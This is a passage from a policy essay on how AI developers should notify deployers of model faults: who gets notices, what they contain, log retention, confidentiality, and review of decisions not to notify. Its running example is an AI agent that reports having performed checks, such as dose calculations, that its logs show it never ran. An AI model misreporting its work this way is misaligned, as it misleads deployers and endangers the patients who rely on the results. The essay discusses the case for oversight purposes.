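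#### Who receives the notice

A regulator can look for patterns and check that the developer acts, but it might not pass a warning on to deployers. Notifying deployers directly avoids that problem, and sending the regulator a copy would add little work.

The developer could notify only deployers with suspect results, which would limit unnecessary warnings. If it cannot identify them reliably, it should notify everyone who used the affected version. Some deployers reach a model through another company's product. Longpre and colleagues note that people can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through a direct software connection or inside products such as the coding tool Cursor. A business that uses such a product may not be on the developer's customer list, so the duty would have to require the product's maker to forward the notice. Open-weight models need a public notice as well.

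#### What the notice contains

A short notice can go out sooner, but a vague one leaves most of the work to the deployer, who may have to recheck tasks at, say, 15 minutes each.

| What the notice tells the pharmacy software firm | Tasks to recheck | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some reports may be inaccurate | 5,000 | 1,250 hours |
| The affected version, the dates, and a pattern that 400 tasks match | 400 | 100 hours |
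| How to find tasks whose logs show no sign of the reported check | About 100 | 25 hours |

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, could serve as an agent's flight recorder. If the harness logs every tool the agent used, the deployer can compare the logs with its list of checks. SAFE would require members to keep such evidence after an incident. But a fault may come to light months later, so firms would have to keep logs routinely, which costs money and leaves more confidential data for thieves to steal. A rule could reduce the risk of theft by letting deployers hold their own logs and having the developer tell them what to search for.

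An opinion on safety is of little use without the facts behind it, as with Boeing's letters about the MD-11 bearing. Here the facts are the 2 percent rate, the dates, how the engineer measured the rate and what remains unknown. If the developer called the fault minor, the pharmacy software firm could use these facts to disagree.

#### What stays confidential

Private notices protect trade secrets and give developers time to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. Public notices reach users the developer does not know about and let researchers check the developer's account. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, proposes that SAFE keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication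 was safe.

A drafter could set a similar default for notices to deployers, keeping them private at first and making them public once the repair is in place or a fixed period has passed. Either way, the law should not let contracts forbid deployers from passing the warning on. The pharmacy software firm has to tell the hospitals that use its product, and may need to ask an outside expert to check the dose calculations.

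#### Who reviews a decision not to notify

If the developer didn't have to record its decision, it could classify the false checks as a quality problem, repair them on day 3 and leave nothing for anyone to question. A duty to record the decision and its reasons would create that record, and the Future of Life Institute's rule on missing records would give the developer a reason to keep it, although that rule works only after someone sues.

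Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a quicker check for disputes about jailbreaks. An independent expert would hear appeals against the developer's grading, and the developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert. The company would include the number of overruled cases in its published statistics. The same procedure could cover decisions not to notify deployers, provided that the engineer who found the false checks could start an appeal. Only the developer's own staff would know there was a decision to challenge, so a regulator would also need the power to examine a random sample of closed cases. If it opened one closed file in ten, each unjustified decision would have only a 10 percent chance of being discovered this way, but a developer that made twenty would have an 88 percent chance of having at least one discovered.
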